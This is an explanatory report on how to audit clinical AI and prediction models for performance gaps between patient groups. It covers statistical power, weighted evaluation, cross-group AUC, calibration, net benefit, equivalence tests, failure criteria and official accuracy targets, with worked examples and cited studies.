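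Race had a larger gap than food security, but the gap was significant for fewer diseases because the smallest racial group had only nine diseased patients. None of the 16 age gaps was significant, but the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more, so it can't show that the model treats age groups equally.

The largest gap in the study, for race and insurance combined, came from comparing 14 groups, the smallest of which had three diseased patients. The minimum detectable effect for this comparison is 102 points, which is larger than any possible gap. Lum and colleagues' work suggests that much of the gap could be due to chance. Roy and colleagues link the large gaps in combined groups to compound disadvantage, but they did not test this gap for significance or claim it as a finding.

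The study classed 12 of the 15 characteristics as underpowered because the observed gap was smaller than the minimum detectable effect, but this is probably too pessimistic. Seven of those 12, including language, were significant for all 16 diseases, which would be very unlikely if the tests had so little power. The study's formula assumes that both groups are the size of the smallest one, although the comparison group is often much larger. It also ignores the false-alarm rate, which is calculated from the more numerous healthy patients. An auditor should use the actual size of each group, as in the formula for the difference in drops.

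The pipeline also included a diagnostic that tried to determine whether each disparity came from a model that relied on misleading features of the patient data or from a dataset with wrong diagnoses for some patients. When Roy and colleagues specified which features it should examine, it was right in all 144 cases. They then gave it unrelated features in 48 cases where the model was at fault. It missed the cause every time, reporting no material disparity in 36 cases and attributing the disparity to wrong diagnoses in 12. Its output did not indicate that it had examined the wrong features.

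Another 48 cases had both causes, but the diagnostic could identify only one per case. It attributed 21 cases to the model and 27 to the diagnoses, so every answer was incomplete.

Roy and colleagues recommend printing each test's limits beside its result. For a group comparison, these limits are the number of diseased patients in the smallest group and the minimum detectable effect. For a diagnostic, the auditor should list the features it examined and justify them before the test.

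An auditor can also check a perturbation test using simulated data with a known difference between groups. For example, the auditor can generate results for two groups of the planned sizes, make the drop in one group 5 points larger, and run the full analysis many times. With the group sizes and error rates of the worked example, the analysis would detect this difference only about 21% of the time.

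## What a performance gap between groups means

When a gap between groups is too large to be due to chance, it is tempting to conclude that the model is unfair. The argument runs like this:

1. A fair model performs equally well for every group.
2. This model performs worse for one group than for another.
3. Therefore this model is unfair.

An audit can support the second premise but not the first. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that the first is unreliable because even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups, and a model can score equally across groups on flawed data while failing one of them.

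### The best possible model can perform unequally

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and its diagnostic model's only input is whether their symptoms are mild or severe. In both groups, 10% of patients with mild symptoms and 60% of those with severe symptoms have the disease. The model outputs exactly these probabilities, so nobody could improve it without more information. Doctors treat anyone whose risk is above 20%, which means everyone with severe symptoms.

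| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild symptoms | 500 patients, 50 with the disease | 800 patients, 80 with the disease |
| Severe symptoms | 500 patients, 300 with the disease | 200 patients, 120 with the disease |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 60% |
| Specificity | 69% | 90% |
| Positive results that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| All results that are correct | 75% | 84% |

The model applies the same rule to everyone, but it misses 40% of cases in group B and 14% in group A, because a larger share of group B's cases have mild symptoms. An auditor who looked only at sensitivity would say the model favours group A. But specificity and overall accuracy are higher in group B, and the share of positive results that are correct is the same in both groups.

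Pfohl and colleagues studied several ways in which groups can differ, and in none of them did the best possible prediction guarantee equal performance. The four basic ones are:

- **Case mix.** One group has more patients with certain symptoms or risk factors, but the same symptoms carry the same risk in both groups, as in the invented clinic.
- **Risk.** The same symptoms carry a different risk, perhaps because one group has breathed in mine dust that nobody recorded.
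- **Prevalence.** The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both.
- **Presentation.** The disease is equally common but looks different, as tuberculosis may on an x-ray of lungs that are already scarred.

If the groups differ only in prevalence and the model doesn't use group membership, its sensitivity and specificity will be the same in both groups, however good or bad the model is. In the other three cases, they will generally differ between the groups.

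The same issue arises when a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere. According to *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025), using a model unchanged assumes that a given result means the same risk in the new population. The usual adjustment for prevalence assumes instead that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the invented clinic, only the first assumption is true.

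### Equal scores from flawed data

Now suppose doctors rarely test group B patients with mild symptoms, and so diagnose only 20 of the 80 who have the disease. The records then show 140 cases in group B. The model flags 120 of them, a sensitivity of 86%, the same as in group A. An auditor would report no gap in sensitivity, though the model still misses 80 of the 200 real cases.

Selection can produce the same result even if every diagnosis is correct. If only a quarter of group B's patients with mild symptoms come to the clinic, the data contain 20 mild cases and 120 severe ones, and sensitivity is again 86%. That figure is right for the patients who came but would be wrong for a programme that screened the whole community.

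How patients enter the dataset also affects whether the model's probabilities can be trusted elsewhere. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best model learned from the data still predicts the right risks for each group if entry depends only on recorded symptoms or on group, but may not if entry depends on both the disease and the group. For example, a specialist hospital might receive most of the diagnosed patients from one group but few from the other. The model could then look well calibrated on the hospital's data but predict the wrong risks outside it. An auditor can't detect this problem from the data alone, so they have to find out how patients came to be included.

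### Weighted evaluation

To test whether a known difference between groups explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues weight the whole set of patients so that its mix matches one group's. They then compare that group's performance with the weighted performance:

weight = share of patients with these symptoms who belong to group B

remaining gap = group B's performance − weighted performance of all patients

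In the invented clinic, the weights work out like this:

| Symptoms | All patients | Weight | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,300, of whom 130 have the disease | 800/1,300 = 0.615 | 800, of whom 80 have the disease |
| Severe | 700, of whom 420 have the disease | 200/700 = 0.286 | 200, of whom 120 have the disease |

Before weighting, sensitivity is 76% for all patients and 60% for group B. After weighting, the figure for all patients is also 60% (120/200), so differences in symptoms explain the whole gap.

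If mild symptoms carried a 15% risk in group B instead of 10%, group B's sensitivity would be 50% and the weighted figure 53%. The remaining 3-point gap would show that symptoms don't explain the whole difference between the groups. It looks small because group B's patients make up most of the mild cases in the comparison. Weighting group A alone to match group B's symptoms would give 60%, a gap of 10 points. Pfohl and colleagues prefer to weight the whole population because the weights then always stay between 0 and 1. With group A alone, a type of patient who is rare there could get a very large weight, so a few people would determine the result. If both groups have many patients of every type, the auditor can report both comparisons.

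Case mix can also explain why a model's sensitivity drops more in one group than in another. Suppose blurry images make a model miss an extra 5% of large fractures and an extra 20% of small ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. If small fractures make up 20% of all fractures in group A and 60% in group B, sensitivity will drop by 8 percentage points in group A and 14 in group B. Matching the groups by fracture size would remove the difference.

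The method depends on several assumptions:

- The auditor has recorded and matched the right characteristic. Matching on symptoms suits a difference in case mix, while matching on disease status suits a difference in prevalence. An auditor can also match on the model's score, which tests whether a given score means the same risk in each group.
- The groups overlap. If every patient with mild symptoms belonged to group B, there would be nobody to compare them with.
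- The diagnoses are correct, and the patients represent those who will use the model.
- The model is reasonably good. A model that flagged only patients with mild symptoms would be absurd, but it would pass the test, with a sensitivity of 40% both in group B and in the weighted population.

The last assumption is the easiest to overlook. A model trained on too few patients with mild symptoms might do badly on them in both groups. An auditor who used weighting would then attribute group B's low sensitivity to case mix, although better training could have raised it.

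Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and Californian census records, not on medical data. In the census data, people's characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the models predicted income than when they predicted public health insurance. The team recommends using weighted evaluation alongside ordinary subgroup results.

### Two hospitals with the same AUC

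Acromegaly is a rare disease in which excess growth hormone enlarges the hands, feet and face. Ohmachi, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic acromegaly detection using deep learning on hand images*, trained a model to detect it from photographs of hands, and tested it on 138 patients from three Japanese hospitals that had supplied no training images. One hospital contributed only patients with acromegaly. These are the results for the other two:

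| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 90% |
| Specificity | 86% | 80% |
| Positive results that are correct (positive predictive value) | 44% | 93% |
| Negative results that are correct (negative predictive value) | 98% | 73% |

Ohmachi and colleagues suggest that prevalence and case mix explain the difference in predictive values. The percentages imply that nine of 80 patients at hospital A had acromegaly, compared with about 30 of 40 at hospital B. At hospital A's prevalence, hospital B's sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 36%, so prevalence alone accounts for hospital B's apparent advantage.

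The model's developers hope it will be used in routine health checks. Acromegaly affects at most about 24 people in 100,000, so at the model's overall sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 91%, fewer than one in 400 positive results would be correct.

Every patient without acromegaly came from hospital A or B, so the two hospitals' specificities of 86% and 80% can't combine to give the overall 91%. The team probably chose a new threshold for each subgroup, which can hide a gap that would appear in use. An auditor should use the clinic's threshold for every group.

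### Why the overall AUC is not an average

The model's AUC was 0.90 at two of the three hospitals but 0.96 in the whole test, so the overall AUC was not an average of the hospitals' AUCs. The third hospital had no AUC of its own because all its patients had the disease.

Under one definition in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), a measure is collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of the group values. Sensitivity is collapsible, with each group weighted by its number of diseased patients. The AUC is not, because it compares pairs of patients, and many pairs contain patients from different groups. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) makes the same point about the concordance index, a relative of the AUC that measures how well a model predicts which patients will have an event sooner. The overall index averages over pairs within each group and pairs that span two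 groups.

The invented clinic has four kinds of pair. A tie counts as half correct.

| Patient with the disease | Patient without the disease | Number of pairs | Share ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Group A | 227,500 | 0.77 |
| Group B | Group B | 160,000 | 0.75 |
| Group A | Group B | 280,000 | 0.88 |
| Group B | Group A | 130,000 | 0.65 |
| All patients | All patients | 797,500 | 0.79 |

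The overall AUC is higher than either group's AUC because the model correctly orders so many pairs made up of one patient from group A and one from group B. In the acromegaly test, only about a fifth of the pairs were of patients from the same hospital. To reach 0.96 overall, the model must have correctly ordered nearly 98% of the pairs from different hospitals. An auditor who saw only the overall AUC would have overestimated how well the model separates patients within one hospital.

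### Ranking within a group and across groups

The AUC within group B measures how well the model ranks group B's patients against each other. Clinics usually put everyone in the same queue or apply the same threshold to everyone, so ranking across groups matters too. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced the cross-group AUC to measure this. They used the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, whose maker had cited similar AUCs within racial groups as evidence of fairness.

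The number of cross-group AUCs grows quickly with the number of groups, and five groups already produce 25. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (2026), Wang, Hong and colleagues propose a single figure for each group, the group-level AUC, which covers every pair of patients in which at least one belongs to the group. They also define a group-level concordance index.

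They applied both to PREVENT, a set of equations that predict heart disease and stroke, using the records of 166,088 Americans. These are some of their results:

| Group | AUC within group | Group-level AUC | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
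| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons within groups can miss important disparities. But their two group-level measures give conflicting results about which patients are worse off. Hispanic and Asian patients have the lower group-level AUC and the higher group-level concordance. For patients with public insurance, including the other groups raises the AUC and lowers the concordance. Wang and colleagues call the two patterns related but not identical and do not explain the reversal. Differences in how long each group was followed might contribute, but an auditor should find the cause before reporting that either group is at a disadvantage.

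Combining pairs can also hide a disparity. In the invented clinic, the group-level AUC is 0.79 for both groups, but the model orders 88% of mixed pairs correctly when the diseased patient is from group A and only 65% when that patient is from group B. The combined figure averages these two rates. When there are only a few groups, the auditor should report each direction separately.

The clinic's model is the best possible one, so even a difference between 88% and 65% does not prove that the model is at fault. Group B's diseased patients more often have mild symptoms, so the model often ranks them below group A's healthy patients.

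### Calibration by group

A model can rank patients equally well in two groups while giving one of them probabilities that are too high. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, looked for this problem in the melanoma detector that won a 2020 competition. On 10,982 images from the competition, the detector's AUC was 0.942 for patients under 50 and 0.951 for older patients.

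To test calibration, the team trained additional models to predict where the detector's probabilities were wrong, using information such as age, sex and hospital. They checked whether the predicted errors appeared in held-out images, then shuffled the values of each characteristic in turn to see which ones mattered. Some probabilities were too high and others too low, and age was the patient characteristic most closely linked to these errors.

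The test does not show how large the errors were. The team set the test's tolerance to zero, so in a large dataset it could detect errors too small to affect care. The number of false positives at 95% sensitivity depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. The detector's many false positives therefore don't show that it overestimates risk, though the team cites them as further evidence that it does.

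A second dataset of 603 lesions gives clearer evidence that groups with similar AUCs can differ greatly in specificity. The AUC was 0.853 for patients under 65 and 0.833 for those aged 65 or over. At a single threshold that caught 96% of melanomas overall, specificity was 54% in the younger group and 24% in the older one, so the detector flagged about three quarters of older patients' harmless lesions. Melanoma was twice as common among the older patients' lesions, so their higher scores may partly reflect higher risk. A calibration plot for each age group would help settle this by showing how often lesions with a predicted risk of, say, 20% turned out to be melanoma.

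Dominique and colleagues found little sign that calibration depended on skin tone. But only 22 of the 603 lesions came from patients with the fourth of six skin types, and none from patients with the two darkest, so the study provides almost no evidence about calibration for patients with dark skin.

### Net benefit by group

Net benefit combines correct and false positives according to how doctors value them:

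net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk above which doctors would treat. With t at 20%, each false positive subtracts a quarter of what a true positive adds, so doctors would accept up to four false positives to find one case.

In the invented clinic, the model's net benefit is 0.25 in group A and 0.10 in group B. Group A's is higher partly because the disease is more common there, so the auditor should compare the model with the best simple policy in each group. Treating everyone would give a net benefit of 0.19 in group A and zero in group B, and treating nobody would give zero in both. The model therefore adds about 0.06 in group A and 0.10 in group B, so group B gains more from it even though the model's sensitivity is 26 points lower in that group.

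Like the other measures, net benefit can hide a problem when an auditor calculates it only for the whole population. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) gives an example in which a model, used with a treatment threshold of 3%, raised women's net benefit from 0.0289 to 0.0324 but slightly lowered men's. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall result still favoured the model. That conclusion would be wrong if treating a man with the disease did more than about 2.2 times as much good as treating a woman with it. A well-calibrated model should not do worse than a simple policy, so the first step is to check and correct the model's calibration for men.

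### The burden of missed disease

Someone from group B could reply that the model misses 40% of the people with the disease in their group, and that those people go untreated whether the gap comes from case mix or careless training. Roy and colleagues similarly treat the rate of missed cases as a harm in itself.

This reply is right about the harm. It also shows that a model called the best possible is only the best possible with the information it receives. A blood test for patients with mild symptoms might find many of the cases the model misses.

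This does not mean that the clinic should make the two sensitivities equal. To raise group B's sensitivity using symptoms alone, doctors would have to start treating patients with mild symptoms. Treating all of them would catch 80 more cases but cause 720 more false alarms, or nine per extra case, when the doctors would accept at most four. The clinic could also close the gap by ignoring some of group A's severe cases, but that would help nobody. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* warns that attempts at algorithmic fairness often close gaps this way, by worsening performance for the groups that a model served well. It also points out that unequal benefit can narrow existing health gaps if the group that gains more started in worse health.

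A real gap in sensitivity means that disease goes undetected more often in one group than in another. That is reason enough to look for the cause and a remedy, but the gap does not show that the model caused it.

### Which measures to report

Auditors have too many fairness measures to choose from. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies and found 62 measures. Only 18 were designed for health care, and just one measured clinical usefulness. *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics* reports that the published version covers 42 studies and 63 measures, and that many of the measures depend on a decision threshold. If that threshold is chosen arbitrarily, the gap these measures show between groups is arbitrary too.

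*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares 32 general performance measures. It recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit across a range of thresholds, and the distribution of predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. That is a good default for a model with several possible uses. When an audit concerns one particular use, some measures matter more than others:

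| Use | Main measure for each group | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-out test | Sensitivity at the clinic's operating point | Share of negative results that are wrong, and specificity |
| Triage tool | Share of diseased patients whom the clinic sees in time | Ranking across groups in each direction, and false alarms |
| Probability estimate | Calibration plot | Net benefit at the thresholds doctors use, and AUC within the group |

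Sensitivity alone doesn't show whether a rule-out test is safe for the people it clears. At acromegaly hospital B, sensitivity was 90%, but 27% of the patients with a negative result had the disease. The auditor should calculate the percentage of negative results that are wrong for each group the clinic will test, using the prevalence expected in that group.

Patients in a triage queue compete for the same places, so calculating AUC separately for each group isn't enough. If the invented clinic could see only 700 of its 2,000 patients today, it would see those with severe symptoms. These would include 86% of the diseased patients in group A and 60% of those in group B.

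A probability estimate has to be numerically accurate, because a doctor and patient may use it to decide on surgery or a drug with serious side effects.

The auditor should calculate the chosen measure on both the original and the altered inputs. The AUC within a group isn't enough, because it wouldn't change if a perturbation lowered all the group's scores by the same proportion, as machine B did with the ten invented hip patients.

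## What counts as a failure

After choosing their measures, auditors must decide how bad a result has to be to count as a failure. They can set a threshold for performance in each group, the drop in performance after a perturbation, the difference in that drop between groups, a single kind of error, or performance once the model is in use.

### Five criteria

Suppose a hospital is considering five invented models that detect collapsed lungs on chest x-rays. It sets these limits:

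- Sensitivity must be at least 85% in every group, before and after mild blurring.
- Blurring may lower sensitivity by at most 8 percentage points in any group.
- The drops in two groups may differ by at most 5 points.
- The model must never call a completely collapsed lung normal.
- If sensitivity falls below 85% during use, the hospital stops using the model.

Each model breaks exactly one of them. The table gives sensitivity before and after blurring.

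| Model | Group A | Group B | Other events | Criterion that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93%, then 91% | 82%, then 80% | None | Minimum performance in every group |
| 2 | 98%, then 88% | 98%, then 88% | None | Maximum accuracy drop |
| 3 | 95%, then 94% | 95%, then 88% | None | Maximum difference in drops |
| 4 | 95%, then 94% | 95%, then 94% | It calls one completely collapsed lung normal | Error that must never occur |
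| 5 | 95%, then 94% | 95%, then 94% | Eight months later, new x-ray software cuts sensitivity to 70% | Hard stop during use |

The minimum matters most to patients, because it limits how many cases the model misses for any reason. The two limits on drops give earlier warning. Model 2 still finds 88% of collapsed lungs, but it loses 10 points to mild blur, so it could easily fall below the minimum at a clinic with worse images. Model 3 depends heavily on sharp images only for group B.

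A never event, meaning an error that must never occur, needs a definition narrow enough that two reviewers would agree on whether it happened. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 case histories, each under 16 conditions. Messages offering crisis help appeared more often when patients with suicidal thoughts described no specific method than when they described one. An auditor could have listed a missing crisis message for a patient who describes a method as a never event. A few such failures would barely change an average over all 960 answers.

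One confirmed never event is enough to fail a model, but no test can prove that the rate is zero. If a model makes no such error in 300 relevant cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 relevant cases without an error.

Liu and colleagues recommend a hard stop, as used for other medical devices. Everyone involved agrees on a minimum level of performance beforehand, and the hospital withdraws the device at once if monitoring shows that performance has fallen below that level. Liu and colleagues warn that the correct diagnosis is often not routinely recorded in live use, so a hospital may have to rely on incident reports and user feedback.

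A hard stop also has to allow for chance. Suppose a model's true detection rate for collapsed lungs is 92% and the hospital sees 20 cases a month. If the hospital withdraws the model whenever it finds fewer than 85% of a month's cases, it has a 58% chance of withdrawing a sound model at least once in a year. If it withdraws the model only when it finds 14 or fewer of the 20, the chance drops below 5%. The second rule would still catch a fall to 70% within two months about 83% of the time.

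### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

A p-value above 0.05 may only mean that the test had too few cases to detect a difference, as with the 20 cases in Nigerian Pidgin. Larger studies can also have too few.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. In 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 severely underestimated the urgency once, Gemini 3.5 Flash three times and Grok 4.1 five times. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.223). But a rough 95% confidence interval for Grok's error rate minus ChatGPT's, treating their answers as independent, runs from −2 to 19 percentage points. The data are consistent with no difference between the two, but also with Grok making this error in many more high-risk cases.

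The ChatGPT Health study found no significant effect of patients' race or sex, but it rightly noted that its confidence intervals did not exclude differences large enough to matter clinically.

### Equivalence testing and three verdicts

To show that a difference is small, the auditor has to reverse the usual test and start by assuming that it is large. The auditor first fixes an equivalence margin, Δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter clinically. Two one-sided tests then try to rule out a difference beyond the margin in each direction:

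z₁ = (Δ − d) / SE

z₂ = (d + Δ) / SE

Here d is the measured difference in drops and SE is its standard error. The first test tries to reject a true difference of Δ or more, the second a true difference of −Δ or less. If both z-values exceed 1.96, the auditor has shown equivalence, with at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly doing so. (Many statisticians accept 1.645, which allows a 5% chance.)

Both tests succeed exactly when the whole 95% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Rearranging the formulas shows that z₁ exceeds 1.96 when the interval's upper end, d + 1.96 × SE, is below Δ, and z₂ exceeds 1.96 when its lower end, d − 1.96 × SE, is above −Δ.

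The interval contains the true values that fit the data reasonably well, which leads to three verdicts:

| Verdict | Position of the 95% interval, with a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|
| Failure shown | Entirely above 5, or entirely below −5 |
| Acceptable performance shown | Entirely between −5 and 5 |
| Undecided | Includes 5 or −5 |

An interval entirely below −5 means the perturbation harms the comparison group more. The earlier blurring example, with an interval of −3.6 to 13.6, is undecided.

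When the limit is a minimum value or a maximum drop, only results on one side of it are bad. A model's sensitivity passes if the lower end of its interval is above the minimum, and fails if the upper end is below the minimum.

A high score doesn't always settle whether a system passes or fails. In *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, an Australian study, the software found 31 of 32 cases of referable eye disease, a sensitivity of 96.9%. The confidence interval ran from 83.8% to 99.9%, so the study could not rule out a sensitivity below 85%.

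### An audit with four groups

Suppose an auditor now tests another model for the same hospital group, using x-rays from four care settings and the same limits.

| Setting | Patients with a collapsed lung | Detected, original | Lost | Gained | Detected, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospital | 1,000 | 940 (94%) | 30 | 10 | 920 (92%) |
| District hospital | 800 | 656 (82%) | 32 | 12 | 636 (79.5%) |
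| Rural clinic | 400 | 372 (93%) | 60 | 8 | 320 (80%) |
| Mobile unit | 60 | 56 (93%) | 5 | 1 | 52 (87%) |

The teaching hospital is the comparison group for the difference in drops. These are the 95% intervals and verdicts:

| Setting | Sensitivity on blurred images (minimum 85%) | Drop in points (maximum 8) | Difference in drops (margin 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospital | 90% to 94%: acceptable | 0.8 to 3.2: acceptable | Comparison group |
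| District hospital | 77% to 82%: failure | 0.9 to 4.1: acceptable | −1.5 to 2.5: acceptable |
| Rural clinic | 76% to 84%: failure | 9.2 to 16.8: failure | 7.0 to 15.0: failure |
| Mobile unit | 76% to 93%: undecided | −1.2 to 14.5: undecided | −3.3 to 12.6: undecided |

At the district hospital, the model passes both robustness tests but falls below the minimum, because it already did badly there on the original images. At the rural clinic, the model works well until the images are blurred.

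An auditor who relied on p-values would have misread two of the settings. The drop at the teaching hospital is statistically significant (p = 0.002, exact paired test) but too small to matter. The same test gives p = 0.22 for the mobile unit, which is not significant, even though the true drop there could be 14 points. The mobile unit's intervals for drops are only approximate because so few results changed.

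The auditor would need far more patients to settle the mobile unit's difference in drops. If blur changed the result for 10% of the unit's patients and the true difference were zero, the auditor would need about 500 patients with a collapsed lung for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

If a model must perform acceptably in every group, adding groups doesn't make a wrong approval more likely, because one unsafe group is enough to block approval. But it does make a sound model less likely to be approved. A sound model with an 80% chance of passing in each of four separate groups has only a 41% chance of passing in all four.

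### Who should bear the burden of proof?

The hospital still has to decide whether to use the model in the mobile unit. One option is to wait until somebody shows that it works there. Patients bear the risk of a missed diagnosis, while the developer earns the money and is usually better placed to collect data. If an inconclusive result counted as a pass, a developer could also improve its chances by testing fewer patients from the groups where it expected the model to perform poorly.

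The opposing argument is that exclusion can harm the patients it is meant to protect. A unit that sees a few dozen collapsed lungs a year would need more than a decade to collect 500 cases. Liu and colleagues warn that restricting a model to certain groups could legitimise a two-tier health system, in which the excluded groups get worse care. Rare diseases and small ethnic groups might never produce enough cases, so a strict rule would exclude them permanently.

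The better default is to require the developer to prove any claim that the model works for a group, but to decide whether to use it by comparing it with the care available. Suppose the mobile unit's staff find only 60% of collapsed lungs themselves. The model's interval on blurred images is 76% to 93%, so even the lower end is above the staff's rate, although it is still unclear whether the model meets the 85% minimum. Using it while collecting more cases would be reasonable if its false alarms were manageable. If the staff already found 95%, the hospital would have little reason to risk using it.

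Some auditors use a minimum number of cases instead. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (2026) tested models that sort messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It flagged any subgroup with fewer than 30 hazardous cases as too small for reliable conclusions, and published the results with a warning. Publishing them is better than hiding them, but even 30 cases give only an imprecise estimate. If a model found 27 of 30, the interval would run from 74% to 97%. Fewer than 30 cases can also be enough to show a failure. A model that missed 15 of 20 would clearly have failed an 85% minimum.

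### Where limits come from

A limit should reflect what happens to patients after a mistake. In a group with 200 cases a year, a 5-point drop in sensitivity means ten more missed cases. Ten missed collapsed lungs would be much worse than ten missed cases of early eye disease.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this kind of reasoning to IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. According to the agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a missed case may delay treatment, but the disease progresses slowly and later screening offers another chance to find it. A false alarm sends the patient for an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

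Later screening may not catch a patient the model missed, because a model can repeat its mistakes. In a separate test of 24 people, IDx-DR gave 23 of them the same result in all ten rounds of photographs. Screening a missed patient again a week later would therefore probably achieve little. A test a year later could help if the disease had become easier to see, but an auditor shouldn't treat the two tests as independent chances to detect it.

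Auditors can also base limits on current care, though its performance can be hard to measure. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% or 73% of cases. A limit based on the first study would require the AI to find less than half as many cases as a limit based on the third.

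Current care can also be unequal. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses assigned the correct urgency to 40.3% of children aged 0 to 2 and to 52% to 57% of older children. ChatGPT 4o was right for 73% to 78% of children in every age group. If the auditor required a model only to match the nurses in each group, the minimum accuracy would be lowest for the youngest children. The auditor could avoid this by setting one minimum for all ages, at least as high as the nurses' accuracy in their best age group.

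### Official targets

Official minimums exist for some uses. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) replaced the 2014 target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity with separate minimums for three types of test:

| Type of test | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate enough to use alone | 90% | 80% |
| One of two screening tests in sequence | 90% | 60% |
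| Cheap and easy to use where other tests can't reach | 60% | 98% |

WHO worked backwards from what a screening programme should achieve. It wanted screening followed by a diagnostic test to find at least 60% of tuberculosis cases, or 50% for the third type. It also wanted about 5% of the people sent for diagnostic testing to have tuberculosis, because the tests are expensive and their results are harder to interpret when the disease is rarer.

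In a population of 1,000 people, ten of whom have tuberculosis, a test that met the old target would flag nine of them, along with 297 people who don't have the disease, so only 2.9% of those flagged would have it. Raising specificity to 80% cuts false alarms to 198 and raises that share to 4.3%. Reaching 5% would take a specificity of about 83%, so WHO seems to have rounded down to 80%.

The three products that met the old target in the seven-country comparison had specificities of at most 73.5% at 90% sensitivity. They would miss the new minimum for a test used alone but meet the one for a test used in sequence. Checking those results against the new minimums is only approximate, because the patients in that study had a cough and WHO wants people with symptoms to go straight to diagnostic testing.

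In the United States, the performance thresholds for retinal software depend on the product. The federal rule, eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, requires developers to report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals, but sets no minimum for any of them. The FDA's summary for IDx-DR gives thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists thresholds of 82% and 87% for a later product under the same rule.

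Even the thresholds for IDx-DR are less strict than they look. Abràmoff and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.2% (interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and say it exceeded the 85% endpoint, but their statistical test had to rule out only a sensitivity below 75%. Under the three verdicts, sensitivity was acceptable against a limit of 75% and undecided against 85%. Specificity was 90.7% (interval 88.3% to 92.7%), so it passed against both 82.5% and the 77.5% used in the test.

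Neither WHO's minimums nor the American thresholds for IDx-DR apply separately to each patient group. WHO encourages manufacturers to develop tests that work better for children, pregnant women and people with HIV, but sets no separate figures for them. It also calls all its criteria indicative rather than absolute. The American rule requires developers to examine how results vary with the operator and the camera, both part of the care setting, but it does not require results by age, sex or ethnicity.

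The IDx-DR trial tested for such differences and found no significant effect of race or sex on sensitivity. But only 12 of the 819 participants in the analysis were Asian. At the trial's overall disease rate, about three of them would have had the disease. Even if the software had detected all three, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would have run from 29% to 100%. An auditor can therefore use an official minimum, but has to apply it to each group and collect enough cases from each to test it.

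### The average or the worst case

A model whose average score meets the minimum can still occasionally make a disastrous mistake. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, argue that worst-case failures are a better indicator of clinical safety than average scores. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

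Three clinicians wrote 1,500 scenarios about subjects such as diagnosis, privacy, ethics and billing, and the team drew 690 of them at random. Some included changes such as conflicting details, missing context or a different patient background. Eleven language models responded, and GPT-5 scored the responses from 0 to 1 on a seven-part scale. People reviewed 760 responses, about 10% of the total, including all those to high-risk scenarios. These are some of the results:

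| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.050 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.070 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.091 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.208 | 0.00 |

Feier and colleagues argue that one missed urgent referral can outweigh many good answers. Claude Opus 4.1 had the third-highest mean score of the 11 models but failed at least one scenario completely, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model, never scored below 0.53.

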